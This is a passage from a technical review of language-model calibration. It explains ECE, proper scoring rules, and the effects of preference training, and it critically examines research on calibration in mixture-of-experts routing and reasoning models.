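# Calibration of mixture-of-experts and chain-of-thought language models

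## What calibration means, and how routing and reasoning enter a model's probabilities

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a calibrated language model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so no single answer can confirm or refute it. It matters because people and programs use confidence to decide which answers to accept and which to check, and overconfidence leads them to accept wrong answers without checking.

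Two common designs complicate the matter for language models. Mixture-of-experts models send each piece of text through a few of many sub-networks, so a selection inside the network affects every probability that comes out. Reasoning models write a long intermediate text before they answer, so the probability of the answer depends on a text that the model has only just produced. (Engineers who prune or compress models also speak of "calibration data", meaning sample text that they run through a model to guide the compression, which is a different thing.)

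### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into bins by confidence (ten bins of equal width is customary), find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

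Here N is the number of answers, |B_m| is the number in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence and gets 45 right, for an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.15. It gives the other 40 at 0.6 confidence and gets 24 right, for an accuracy of 0.6 and no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A lower ECE is better. The formula drops the sign of each gap, so one cannot tell from the ECE alone whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

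ECE can also be perfect for a confidence score that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example got 69 of 100 questions right, so if it had reported 0.69 every time, its ECE would be zero. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about a system that guesses between two options and always reports 50%. Researchers therefore often report AUROC alongside ECE. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Reporting 0.69 every time gives 0.5, the same as guessing. The original model scores about 0.58, which is only slightly better. AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged but make the calibration much worse.

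A proper scoring rule takes account of both. Its expected score is best when the reported probability is the true one, and it is strictly proper if no other report does equally well. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) gives the formal definition. One example is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If the true chance is q and the model reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest only at p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is strictly proper too. In the running example, the original, overconfident model has a Brier score of 0.222. Reporting 0.69 for every answer lowers the score to 0.214, and keeping the two groups of answers but correcting 0.9 to 0.75 lowers it further, to 0.209.

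### Why next-token training tends to calibrate

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. The model's probability for a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, given the tokens before it. The training loss is log loss on each token, which is strictly proper. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) explains that such a loss reaches its minimum only when every predicted distribution equals the true one, so a model at that minimum would be calibrated.

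No real model gets there, and minimizing a proper loss within a restricted family of models does not guarantee calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with logistic regression on one variable. One class is spread evenly between −3 and 1, the other between −1 and 3. Predicting 0.5 everywhere would be perfectly calibrated, but the fitted curve has a lower loss and is badly miscalibrated. The paper also proves that perfect calibration is equivalent to a local condition, that no relabelling of the predictor's outputs would lower the loss. For example, if a model is right only 60% of the time when it reports 0.7, changing every 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the loss. A large network can represent such relabellings with a little extra depth, so training has presumably made the easy improvements already.

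That last step is a plausible assumption about training, but it has not been proved. Błasiok and colleagues note that it fits the history of image classifiers. An earlier generation of classifiers largely memorized small data sets, so their training loss stopped tracking their loss on new images, and they were poorly calibrated.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyse one relabelling of a language model's probabilities. They let A be the set of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. They multiply the probability of each text in A by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss in s is the model's total probability for A minus the true probability of A. If the two differ, a small change in s lowers the loss, so training has not finished. The argument covers a single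 threshold, so it guarantees less than a low ECE would.

Both arguments concern the probabilities of strings, but a user cares about meaning, and "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to groups of texts with the same meaning. They ran over 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, drawing 50 responses to each question and taking the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. The theory requires that the model can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. Step-by-step reasoning tends to violate that requirement, and base models that used it on the mathematics sets became underconfident.

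### What preference training does to it

Developers then turn the base model into an assistant. Instruction tuning continues training with log loss on example answers. Preference training uses people's choices between pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model trained to predict those choices, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the pairs directly. Neither preference method minimises a proper loss on correct answers.

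OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) was an early report that post-training had damaged a model's calibration. On part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, the model's probabilities for the options A to D closely matched its accuracy before post-training but not after. Tian and colleagues offer the natural explanation that reinforcement learning pushes probability towards the most preferred answer, rather than towards how often each answer is right. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, training tends to drive the model's relative preference above 70%, and the effect carries over to multiple-choice letters. Their four preference-trained models had ECEs from 0.14 to 0.20. But they chose those four for their poor calibration and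 found the official Llama-3.1-8B decently calibrated, so the range does not describe a typical model.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) covers more model families than earlier evidence. It compares base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU. With the same plain prompt, average ECE was 0.062 for the base versions and 0.193 for the instruction-tuned versions, rising to 0.220 when the latter used the chat format that users see. Most of the increase therefore comes from the changed weights and only a little from the format. The overall rise was from 0.040 to 0.137 for Qwen3 30B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B, whose accuracy improved from 49% to 58%. The instruction-tuned versions are the finished public models, so the comparison cannot show which stage of training is responsible.

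The evidence on that question conflicts. Nakkiran and colleagues compared versions of one model, Mistral-7B, and found that the base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was poorly calibrated, as the proper-loss argument predicts. But *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports no significant further rise in ECE when RLHF followed three rounds of instruction tuning on Alpaca, a set of example instructions and answers. Repeated passes over a small data set may already have harmed calibration, as with the old image classifiers, though neither experiment tests this.

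Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, found the opposite effect. In the Qwen3 family, post-trained versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC than base versions, at every size and on three measures of confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that ECE in Qwen3 4B rose from 0.043 to 0.242 after post-training. The two set-ups differ a good deal. Tao and colleagues used the harder MMLU-Pro, asked for a short chain of reasoning, and discarded responses in the wrong format, which probably affects base models most. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read the probability of the answer letter straight after the question. The evidence that post-training harms calibration is strong for immediate answers, but much weaker for answers that follow some reasoning.

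*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on 22,267 factual questions with short free-text answers. ECE rose from 0.018 in the base LLaMA-3.1-8B to 0.262 in the instruction-tuned version, and it also rose in the other four pairs. Accuracy fell by about eight to eleven points in every pair, which by itself widens the gap between confidence and accuracy. The number of wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more grew at least tenfold. The direction of that change is more trustworthy than its size, because the paper's tables are inconsistent, with a 35-fold increase for Qwen3-8B in one and a tenfold increase in another.

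Preference training also inflates the confidence that models state, because the reward model can favour answers that express high confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, gave a reward model pairs of identical answers, one with a high confidence score appended and the other with a low one. When people had preferred the answer, the reward model scored the high-confidence copy higher 2,884 times and the low-confidence copy higher 89 times. When people had rejected the answer, the split was still 2,598 to 374.

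### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model represents each token as a hidden vector, a long list of numbers that each layer updates. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the feed-forward network in some or all layers with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token.

Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, describe the standard layer. The router multiplies the token's vector u by a matrix W to get one score per expert. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, turns them into positive weights p that add up to one. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest weights (top-k routing) and runs only those. Its output y is the weighted sum of what they return:

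$$\mathbf{p} = \text{softmax}(\mathbf{u}W), \qquad \mathbf{y} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_i\, E_i(\mathbf{u})$$

With four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the output is 0.64 times the first expert's vector plus 0.24 times the second's. Some models rescale these two weights to add up to one. The design skips the other two experts so that the parameter count can grow while the computation per token stays about the same.

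The router's weights are spread over experts and have no direct link to whether an answer is right, so they should not be read as the model's confidence, even though they look like probabilities. Each expert's output E_i(u) is a hidden vector rather than a set of probabilities, and it passes into further layers with their own routers and experts. The model converts a vector into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer. A model with 40 MoE layers that writes 1,000 tokens makes about 40,000 routing selections, none of which directly chooses between answers. Theorems about mixing calibrated forecasters assume experts that output probabilities, so they apply to language models only by analogy.

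MoE is now the standard design among open models. Li and Wicker found that every non-proprietary model in the top fifty of LMArena's text leaderboard, which ranks chat models by users' votes, used MoE.

### Chain of thought and reasoning models

A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer, such as the steps of a calculation or a comparison of the options. At first, people got models to write one by asking for it in the prompt. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write a long chain by default. They may train it to imitate chains from a stronger model, or use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes its own chains and receives a reward when the final answer passes an automatic check.

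Imitation uses log loss. The usual RLVR reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the confidence, so it does not reward calibration, and a lucky guess earns the full reward. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) shows that the choice of method matters even when the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the mathematics problems used for training are the same. With confidence measured before the chain of thought, the starting model had an average AUROC of 0.594 over four benchmarks, and the version trained with reinforcement learning had 0.320. A value below 0.5 means that confidence tended to be higher on the problems the model got wrong.

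### Four signals of confidence

A model that writes text has no single agreed measure of confidence. Experimenters measure it in four ways, and the results can differ widely for the same question. Suppose a reasoning model ends its chain with "42". The probability of that final token may be 0.99, while only six of ten fresh attempts at the problem end in 42, and the model outputs 90% when prompted for its confidence.

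The 0.99 is the answer-token probability, which is the probability of the final answer token given the question and the one chain of thought the model wrote. If the developer gives access to token probabilities, we can get this value exactly and with little computation. It differs from the marginal answer probability, which averages over all the chains the model might have written.

Average token probability uses the whole text instead of its last token. Multiplying the probabilities of all tokens would punish length: 200 tokens at 0.99 each have a product of only 0.13. Huang and colleagues and Tao and colleagues therefore take the geometric mean,

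$$\bar{p} = \Bigl[\,p(y_1 \mid x)\cdot p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\Bigr]^{1/T}$$

where x is the question and y_1 to y_T are the tokens of the response. In the case just given it returns 0.99. For a short factual answer the mean says something about the fact. In a long response most tokens concern wording and routine steps, and their probabilities can swamp the few on which the answer turns.

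To measure agreement between samples, the experimenter runs the model several times, groups answers with the same meaning, and takes the share of runs that gave the most common answer, such as six in ten. With enough runs, this share estimates the marginal probability of that answer. The method doesn't require access to token probabilities, but it multiplies the compute needed, and in free text a second model often has to judge which answers match. Tian and colleagues used ten samples per question and found no meaningful gain from using twenty.

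Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports in its output, as a number or in words such as "probably". Tao and colleagues measured hedging words by having a separate model judge how much doubt each response conveyed. In their comparison of 80 models, this score did better than both stated numbers and average token probability. Results for stated numbers are mixed. On trivia questions, Tian and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.024 for GPT-4's stated confidence and 0.078 for agreement between samples. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked chat models for a percentage on each of four options in turn and got ECEs between 0.41 and 0.71. The same answer also got a percentage 18 points higher on average when the prompt presented it as the model's own than when it came from the user.

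## Calibrated experts can form a miscalibrated mixture

Suppose a mixture has one expert that is reliable on mathematics and another that is reliable on history, and people start asking more mathematics questions. *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift* (Wong, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether the mixture stays reliable depends on how the router combines the two experts.

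Their mixture is simpler than a language model. Each expert k outputs a probability f_k(x) that a label applies to the input x, for example that a comment is toxic. The router gives each expert a weight r_k(x), the weights add up to one, and the prediction is the weighted average:

$$f(x) = \sum_{k} r_k(x)\, f_k(x)$$

Hard routing gives one expert a weight of 1 and the others 0, while soft routing divides the weight among several experts. Wong and colleagues assume that every expert is calibrated in training on the inputs it receives. This favorable assumption rules out unreliable experts as the explanation for any failure of the mixture.

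### Hard routing

A hard router divides the inputs into regions, one for each expert. The prediction then depends on only two things, which expert the router chose and what probability that expert gave. Write h(X) for the chosen expert, and let Y be 1 when the label applies and 0 otherwise. The experts are calibrated if, for every expert k and every probability p,

$$P\bigl(Y = 1 \mid h(X) = k,\ f_k(X) = p\bigr) = p$$

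If the mathematics and history experts are each right on 80% of the questions where their confidence is 0.8, then the mixture is also right on 80% of those questions, whatever share each expert answers. Changing how often the router uses each expert therefore leaves the mixture calibrated. The same holds for any other shift that doesn't change each expert's success rate at each confidence level.

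That condition excludes many cases. Suppose the mathematics expert assigns 0.8 confidence to its answers on algebra questions, where it is right 95% of the time, and on equally many geometry questions, where it is right 65% of the time. It is calibrated on this mix, but it would become overconfident if the share of geometry questions grew. Hard routing protects calibration against changes in the share of questions each expert receives, but not against changes in the mix of questions within one expert's region.

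### Soft routing

With soft routing each input counts towards several experts at once, so Wong and colleagues weight the definition. Expert k is calibrated if its errors average out to zero at each probability p it gives, with every input counted in proportion to the expert's weight on it:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r_k(X)\,(Y - f_k(X)) \mid f_k(X) = p\,\bigr] = 0$$

Averaging over p and summing over the experts gives E[Y − f(X)] = 0, so the mixture is right on average over all inputs. Calibration also requires the errors to average to zero at every level of the mixture's confidence.

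Even a mixture that meets this stricter condition in training can lose its calibration when the inputs change. Take two experts that both output 0.70 for every input, and three groups of inputs:

| Group | Share in training | Weight of expert 1 | Weight of expert 2 | True rate | Share after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 10% |
| B | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 80% |
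| C | 25% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 10% |

Expert 1's total weight in training is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. The true rate on its weighted inputs is (0.05 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.85) / 0.5 = 0.70, which matches its output, so it is calibrated. Expert 2 has the same weights in reverse order, so its true rate is also 0.70 and it is calibrated too. The mixture outputs 0.70 everywhere and is also calibrated, because the overall true rate is 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.70.

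If the shares of groups A, B and C change to 10%, 80% and 10%, the overall true rate falls to 0.085 + 0.44 + 0.085 = 0.61. The experts' outputs, the weights and the true rate within each group stay the same, so the mixture still outputs 0.70 and its ECE rises from zero to 0.09. In training, the mixture's output was too low for groups A and C and too high for group B, and these errors cancelled.

Proposition 4.1 of the paper generalises this. Let S be the full configuration for an input, meaning all the routing weights and all the experts' predictions, and let m(S) be the true rate among training inputs with that configuration. A shift makes some configurations more common and others rarer. Write a(S) for the factor by which it does so, and suppose that the true rate for each configuration stays fixed. Then the mixture's average error at confidence p becomes

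$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\bigl[Y - f(X) \mid f(X) = p\bigr] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\bigl[a(S)\,(m(S) - p) \mid f(X) = p\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\bigl[a(S) \mid f(X) = p\bigr]}$$

In the example, a(S) is 0.4, 1.6 and 0.4, and m(S) − p is 0.15, −0.15 and 0.15. The numerator is 0.015 − 0.12 + 0.015 = −0.09 and the denominator is 1, so the gap is again 0.09.

The proposition adds that the mixture stays calibrated under every shift of this kind if and only if m(S) = f(X) for practically all inputs. This means the mixture's confidence must be correct for each configuration separately. If every deviation is zero, no reweighting can produce an error, which proves one direction. For the other, if some configurations have a true rate above the mixture's confidence, a shift that keeps only those makes the mixture underconfident. Likewise, keeping only configurations with a true rate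 below it makes the mixture overconfident. In the example, keeping only group B would leave a true rate of 0.55 against an output of 0.70.

Although Wong and colleagues write that such a shift breaks the mixture while each expert remains calibrated on its own weighted inputs, the experts are calibrated on the training data and need not be after the shift. In the example, both experts have a true rate of 0.61 on their new weighted inputs, so they are off by as much as the mixture. The experts' weighted errors always add up to the mixture's overall error, so if the mixture is wrong on average, at least one expert must be wrong too. Soft-routed experts, unlike hard-routed ones, share their inputs, so a change in how common the configurations are can change what each expert has to predict.

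Single classifiers can have the same weakness. One that gave 0.70 to groups A, B and C would fail in the same way under the same shift. If a model gives equal confidence to groups with different success rates, its calibration depends on the proportions of those groups. Wong and colleagues show that calibrating the parts of a soft mixture does not remove that dependence.

### When the experts disagree

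Wong and colleagues expect the most miscalibration where several experts have substantial weight and disagree. Predictions of 0.9 and 0.5 with equal weights average to 0.70, and so do predictions of 0.8 and 0.4 with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The mixture gives both cases the same prediction, even though their true rates can differ. Where the experts agree, the weights hardly affect the prediction.

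This is a reasonable guess about where to look, but the proposition doesn't include it. In the example, the two experts agree on every input and the mixture still fails, because the weights contain information about the outcome that the prediction doesn't use.

Disagreement also causes miscalibration even without shift. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a non-trivial weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is always uncalibrated. With fixed weights, the average is underconfident, and *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that this underconfidence is proportional to the expected disagreement between the forecasters.

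Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, explain why averaging the probabilities of separately trained, calibrated classifiers can produce an underconfident ensemble. The ensemble's confidence in the class it picks can't exceed the average of the members' confidences in the classes they pick. If the members are calibrated, that average equals their average accuracy. But people build ensembles because they are more accurate than their members, so the ensemble's accuracy exceeds its confidence. In tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred classes, ensembles of calibrated networks were underconfident.

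These theorems assume fixed weights, but a router can vary the weights from input to input, so the theorems don't show that every routed mixture is miscalibrated. Underconfidence can also be useful. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) built ensembles of three models for eight image tasks. They applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by one fitted constant before the softmax, either to each member before averaging or to the average afterwards. Scaling the members first gave lower ECE on shifted images, while scaling the average gave lower ECE on familiar images in most of the tasks. On shifted images, two errors probably offset each other, since models tend to become overconfident on unfamiliar data and averaging calibrated members pushes predictions towards underconfidence. This is some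 evidence for calibrating members before combining them, though these ensembles had no router.

### What happened in the experiments

Wong and colleagues tested small mixtures of four experts. Each expert was a single linear layer that took features from one shared network and output a probability for every class. A small router network assigned soft weights to the experts. The team trained all the components together, repeated each run with five random seeds, and computed ECE with 15 bins.

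The experiments used three data sets. CIFAR-10H has 10,000 test pictures in ten classes, each labelled by about 50 people. Its "hard" subset is the 327 pictures on which fewer than 70% of the labels agreed. PACS has pictures of objects in four styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches), and the models were trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. CivilComments has online comments to be classified as toxic or not. Its hard subset is the 41% of test comments that mention a demographic group, because classifiers often mislabel such comments as toxic.

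The comparison included a single classifier on the same kind of shared network, the plain soft mixture, and a mixture whose experts each had temperature scaling before the router combined them. The last two columns are training methods that Wong and colleagues propose. All the figures are ECE:

| Test data | Single classifier | Plain mixture | Calibrated experts | Robust MoE | Robust Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
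| CIFAR-10H, all | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10H, hard | 0.276 | 0.281 | 0.262 | 0.074 | 0.122 |
| PACS, photographs | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| PACS, art | 0.128 | 0.141 | 0.119 | 0.088 | 0.075 |
| PACS, cartoons | 0.166 | 0.171 | 0.147 | 0.108 | 0.135 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.217 | 0.183 | 0.190 | 0.033 | 0.065 |
| CivilComments, all | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
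| CivilComments, hard | 0.105 | 0.108 | 0.101 | 0.037 | 0.040 |

The plain mixture was overconfident on hard pictures, with an average confidence of 0.91 and an accuracy of 0.64. The single classifier was just as badly calibrated (0.276 against 0.281, with standard errors of nearly 0.02). The two are close in almost every row, and the mixture was better calibrated on sketches. Soft routing did no visible harm in these tests, but four linear layers on the same features may not differ enough for the routing to matter.

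The tests also don't match the theory. Proposition 4.1 concerns shifts that leave the true rate for each configuration unchanged. Choosing pictures that people find ambiguous, or moving from photographs to sketches, almost certainly lowers the success rate within configurations as well, which would hurt any classifier. The experiments measure calibration under shift in general, so we can't tell from them how much of the error comes from the mechanism in the proposition.

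### Calibrating each expert

Calibrating each expert separately improved calibration slightly in seven of the eight rows and worsened it slightly on sketches. On hard CIFAR-10H images, it reduced ECE only from 0.281 to 0.262. Wong and colleagues take this as evidence that calibrating the experts is not enough to calibrate the mixture.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experts were probably still overconfident. Across all CIFAR-10H pictures, with no deliberate shift, the mixture of "calibrated" experts had an average confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.92. A mixture can't be more confident than the weighted average of its experts, so the experts' weighted average confidence was at least 0.97. They were therefore overconfident too, unless they were much more accurate individually than together.

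When Wong and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the output of their plain mixture, ECE on all CIFAR-10H pictures fell only from 0.055 to 0.049. Temperature scaling usually does better on familiar data. For the smallest network that Wu and Gales tested, a single temperature on the ensemble's output cut ECE from 0.116 to 0.022. Wong and colleagues' fitting procedure may have stopped too early, or their held-out pictures may have been unrepresentative. In either case, their baseline does not cleanly test whether calibrated experts suffice, and the argument that they do not rests mainly on the mathematics.

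### Two robust training objectives

Since nobody knows in advance which configurations will become more common, Wong and colleagues train against an unfavourable guess. Their Robust MoE objective gives more weight to examples with a high loss, on the assumption that these include the fragile configurations. For a batch of n examples with log losses L_1 to L_n, it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i L_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{\exp(\eta L_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(\eta L_j)}$$

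where η sets how strongly the objective favours hard examples. They used η = 2. Because the log loss is −log p, with p the probability given to the right class, an example's weight is then proportional to 1/p². An example where the right class had probability 0.3 counts nine times as much as one where it had 0.9.

The method guarantees that, for any shifted distribution, the expected loss is at most the objective's value over the whole training distribution plus 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions (a measure of how far apart they are). Because the loss depends on accuracy as well as calibration, this bound does not directly guarantee a low ECE.

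Robust MoE cut ECE from 0.281 to 0.074 on hard CIFAR-10H pictures. That may be about as low as this test can measure, because with 327 pictures spread evenly over a dozen bins, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.06.

On the full set of pictures, however, Robust MoE was less well calibrated than the plain mixture, with an ECE of 0.090 compared with 0.055. The plain mixture was overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.92. Robust MoE was underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.90.

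The formula explains why this should happen. Although the log loss is a proper scoring rule, the reweighted objective is not. Suppose one of two classes is right 90% of the time and the exceptions can't be predicted from the inputs. Ordinary log loss is lowest when the model outputs 0.9. But at that output, the 10% of exceptions would carry 90% of the weight in the robust objective, and with η = 2 the objective is lowest at an output of about 0.62. Some of the improvement on hard pictures must therefore come from the model being less confident in general, which suits pictures that it often gets wrong.

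But a uniform lowering of confidence can't explain the whole difference. Average confidence fell by 0.19 from easy pictures to hard ones in Robust MoE, and by only 0.07 in the plain mixture. After temperature scaling of the final output, Robust MoE still had a lower ECE than the plain mixture, both on hard pictures (0.115 against 0.262) and on all pictures (0.036 against 0.049).

Robust MoE also reduced accuracy on some of the data. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.4% on all CIFAR-10H images, from 63.7% to 61.2% on the hard ones, and from 76.7% to 69.2% on art in PACS. It hardly changed on sketches, and on CivilComments it rose slightly, from 91.2% to 91.4%, while ECE fell by nearly two thirds. Better calibration is therefore not always worth the lost accuracy, though in some settings no accuracy is lost.

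Robust Filtered is meant to be more selective. It keeps the ordinary average loss over the whole batch and adds the reweighted loss for a subset of examples. The subset contains examples where the mixture's loss exceeds the best expert's loss, or where the experts' predictions vary enough around the mixture's. Robust Filtered gave the lowest ECE on the full set of CIFAR-10H pictures, 0.013, with an accuracy of 91.0%. On hard pictures, its ECE of 0.122 was worse than Robust MoE's. On art, it lost less accuracy than Robust MoE (73.2%) and was better calibrated.

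It is doubtful that the selection causes the improvement. The mixture's probability for the right class is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, so it can never exceed the best expert's. The threshold for the difference in loss is only one millionth, so nearly every example on which the experts differ at all will pass it. The ordinary loss term, which pushes confidence back up, may explain most of the difference between the two methods.

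A single classifier trained with the robust objective would have helped to show what the objective corrects, but Wong and colleagues didn't include one. They also didn't include a hard-routed mixture. They did test frequency-aware gradient rectification, an existing method that blocks training updates that would worsen calibration and doesn't take routing into account. It cut ECE on the hard CivilComments subset from 0.108 to 0.065, more than half of the improvement that Robust MoE achieved, so much of the miscalibration can evidently be reduced without addressing the router.

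### From averaged probabilities to language models

The mixture in the proposition averages probabilities once, at the end, whereas a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model combines hidden vectors in many layers. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each MoE layer in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts, and the router picks four for each token and weights their outputs by a softmax over those four scores. The router combines hard routing, in choosing the four, with soft routing, in weighting them, so neither the hard-routing nor the soft-routing half of the argument applies as it stands.

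Part of the mathematics does carry over, because the proof of Proposition 4.1 only requires that S determine the model's output. S could therefore be the complete record of a language model's routing selections and hidden vectors. The model would then stay calibrated under every reweighting of those internal states only if its confidence were correct for each one. But the same is true of a dense model, with its hidden vectors as S, so the result gives no reason to expect one design to be worse than the other.

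The premise that each expert is calibrated does not apply to experts that return hidden vectors, because they produce no probabilities that could be calibrated or rescaled before the router combines their outputs. Calibration has to be measured on the model's final answers, as Wong and colleagues also recommend for mixtures in general.

Wong and colleagues expect the problem to persist in large models and perhaps to grow, since more experts allow more configurations for a shift to reweight. With 128 experts, there are more than ten million possible sets of four in a single layer. But the proposition depends on how much the configurations' success rates differ at the same confidence, which this count does not show. They did not test large or text-generating mixtures, so the evidence on language models has to come from experiments with top-k routing itself.

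## Fixed expert selection and overconfidence

A top-k router selects one set of expert networks for each token, even when another set scored almost as well. Li and Wicker argue that this makes MoE language models overconfident. They built two kinds of router that treat the selection as uncertain, and ECE fell by as much as 94%. Their experiments are good evidence that changing the router can improve a fine-tuned model's calibration, but much weaker evidence that fixed selection caused the overconfidence.

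### Near ties between experts

A router might give four experts scores of 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 0, which a softmax turns into weights of about 0.35, 0.32, 0.29 and 0.05. With k = 2, the layer runs the first two experts. If a slight change in the input raises the third score by 0.11, the third expert replaces the second. In a model that rescales the chosen weights to add up to one, the second expert had 0.475 of the weight, so nearly half of the layer's output now comes from a different network.

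Scores of 2.0, 1.9, −3 and −3 would give the same rescaled weights as the original scores, and so the same output, even though no other expert comes close to displacing the second. In this sense top-k routing hides uncertainty, because the experts' combined output is the same whether the selection was clear or nearly tied.

Later layers can still recover some of that information. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025), a master's thesis that preceded the paper with Wicker, describes the standard design, in which the layer adds the experts' output to its input vector. The router computed its scores from that same vector, so later layers also receive the evidence of a near tie.

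Even if near ties were completely hidden from the later layers, the model would not have to be overconfident. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions with a clear selection and 60% of questions with a near tie, that there are equally many of each, and that the later layers receive identical vectors in both cases. A confidence of 0.7 on every question is perfectly calibrated, and log loss pushes the model towards it. The model can't rank the safer answers above the riskier ones, however, which lowers its AUROC. It would become overconfident only if near ties became more common than in training, and that kind of shift can also disrupt the calibration of soft mixtures and single classifiers.

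### How easily the selection changes

To measure how stable expert selection is, Li and Wicker added random noise to the token vectors just before the attention step that precedes the router. They used Jaccard similarity (the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either) to compare the experts selected with and without the noise. Qwen1.5-MoE selects four of 60 experts per token, so replacing one of the four gives a similarity of 3/5, or 0.6.

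In Qwen, the average similarity was 0.938 at a noise level of 0.001 and 0.924 at 0.002. It dropped to 0.614 at 0.005 and to 0.532 at 0.010, where more than one of the four experts changed on average. Over the same range, similarity fell from 0.946 to 0.422 in IBM's Granite, which selects eight of 40 experts, and from 0.956 to 0.624 in DeepSeek-MoE, which selects six of 64.

The higher noise levels are larger than they sound. In the procedure Li and Wicker describe, the noise level is a fraction of the average length of the token vectors, and noise of that size is added to every coordinate. Qwen's vectors have 2,048 coordinates, so a level of 0.010 produces a noise vector 0.010 × √2048 ≈ 0.45 times as long as the vector it disturbs. At 0.001 the ratio is about 0.045, and the expert selection hardly changes. Li and Wicker averaged over only ten layers of each model, chosen because their routers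 were the most easily disturbed.

Selecting different experts doesn't necessarily change the answer. Two experts with almost equal scores may process the token in much the same way, and the test doesn't measure the probabilities of the final answers.

### Making the selection random

An experiment on Granite suggested that some randomness in expert selection could improve calibration. Li and Wicker changed one layer at a time. They divided the router scores by a temperature T, applied a softmax, and sampled k experts from the resulting probabilities instead of taking the top k. With scores of 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 0 and a temperature of 0.3, the third expert is among the two selected in about 53% of draws and the fourth in fewer than 1%. In the middle and later layers, a temperature of 0.3 lowered ECE and left accuracy about the same, but random selection in the first two layers severely reduced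 accuracy.

Li and Wicker then set out to learn the right amount of randomness for each token. They treat the selection z as a hidden random choice. In principle, the model's prediction for an answer y to a question x should then be an average over all the possible selections:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

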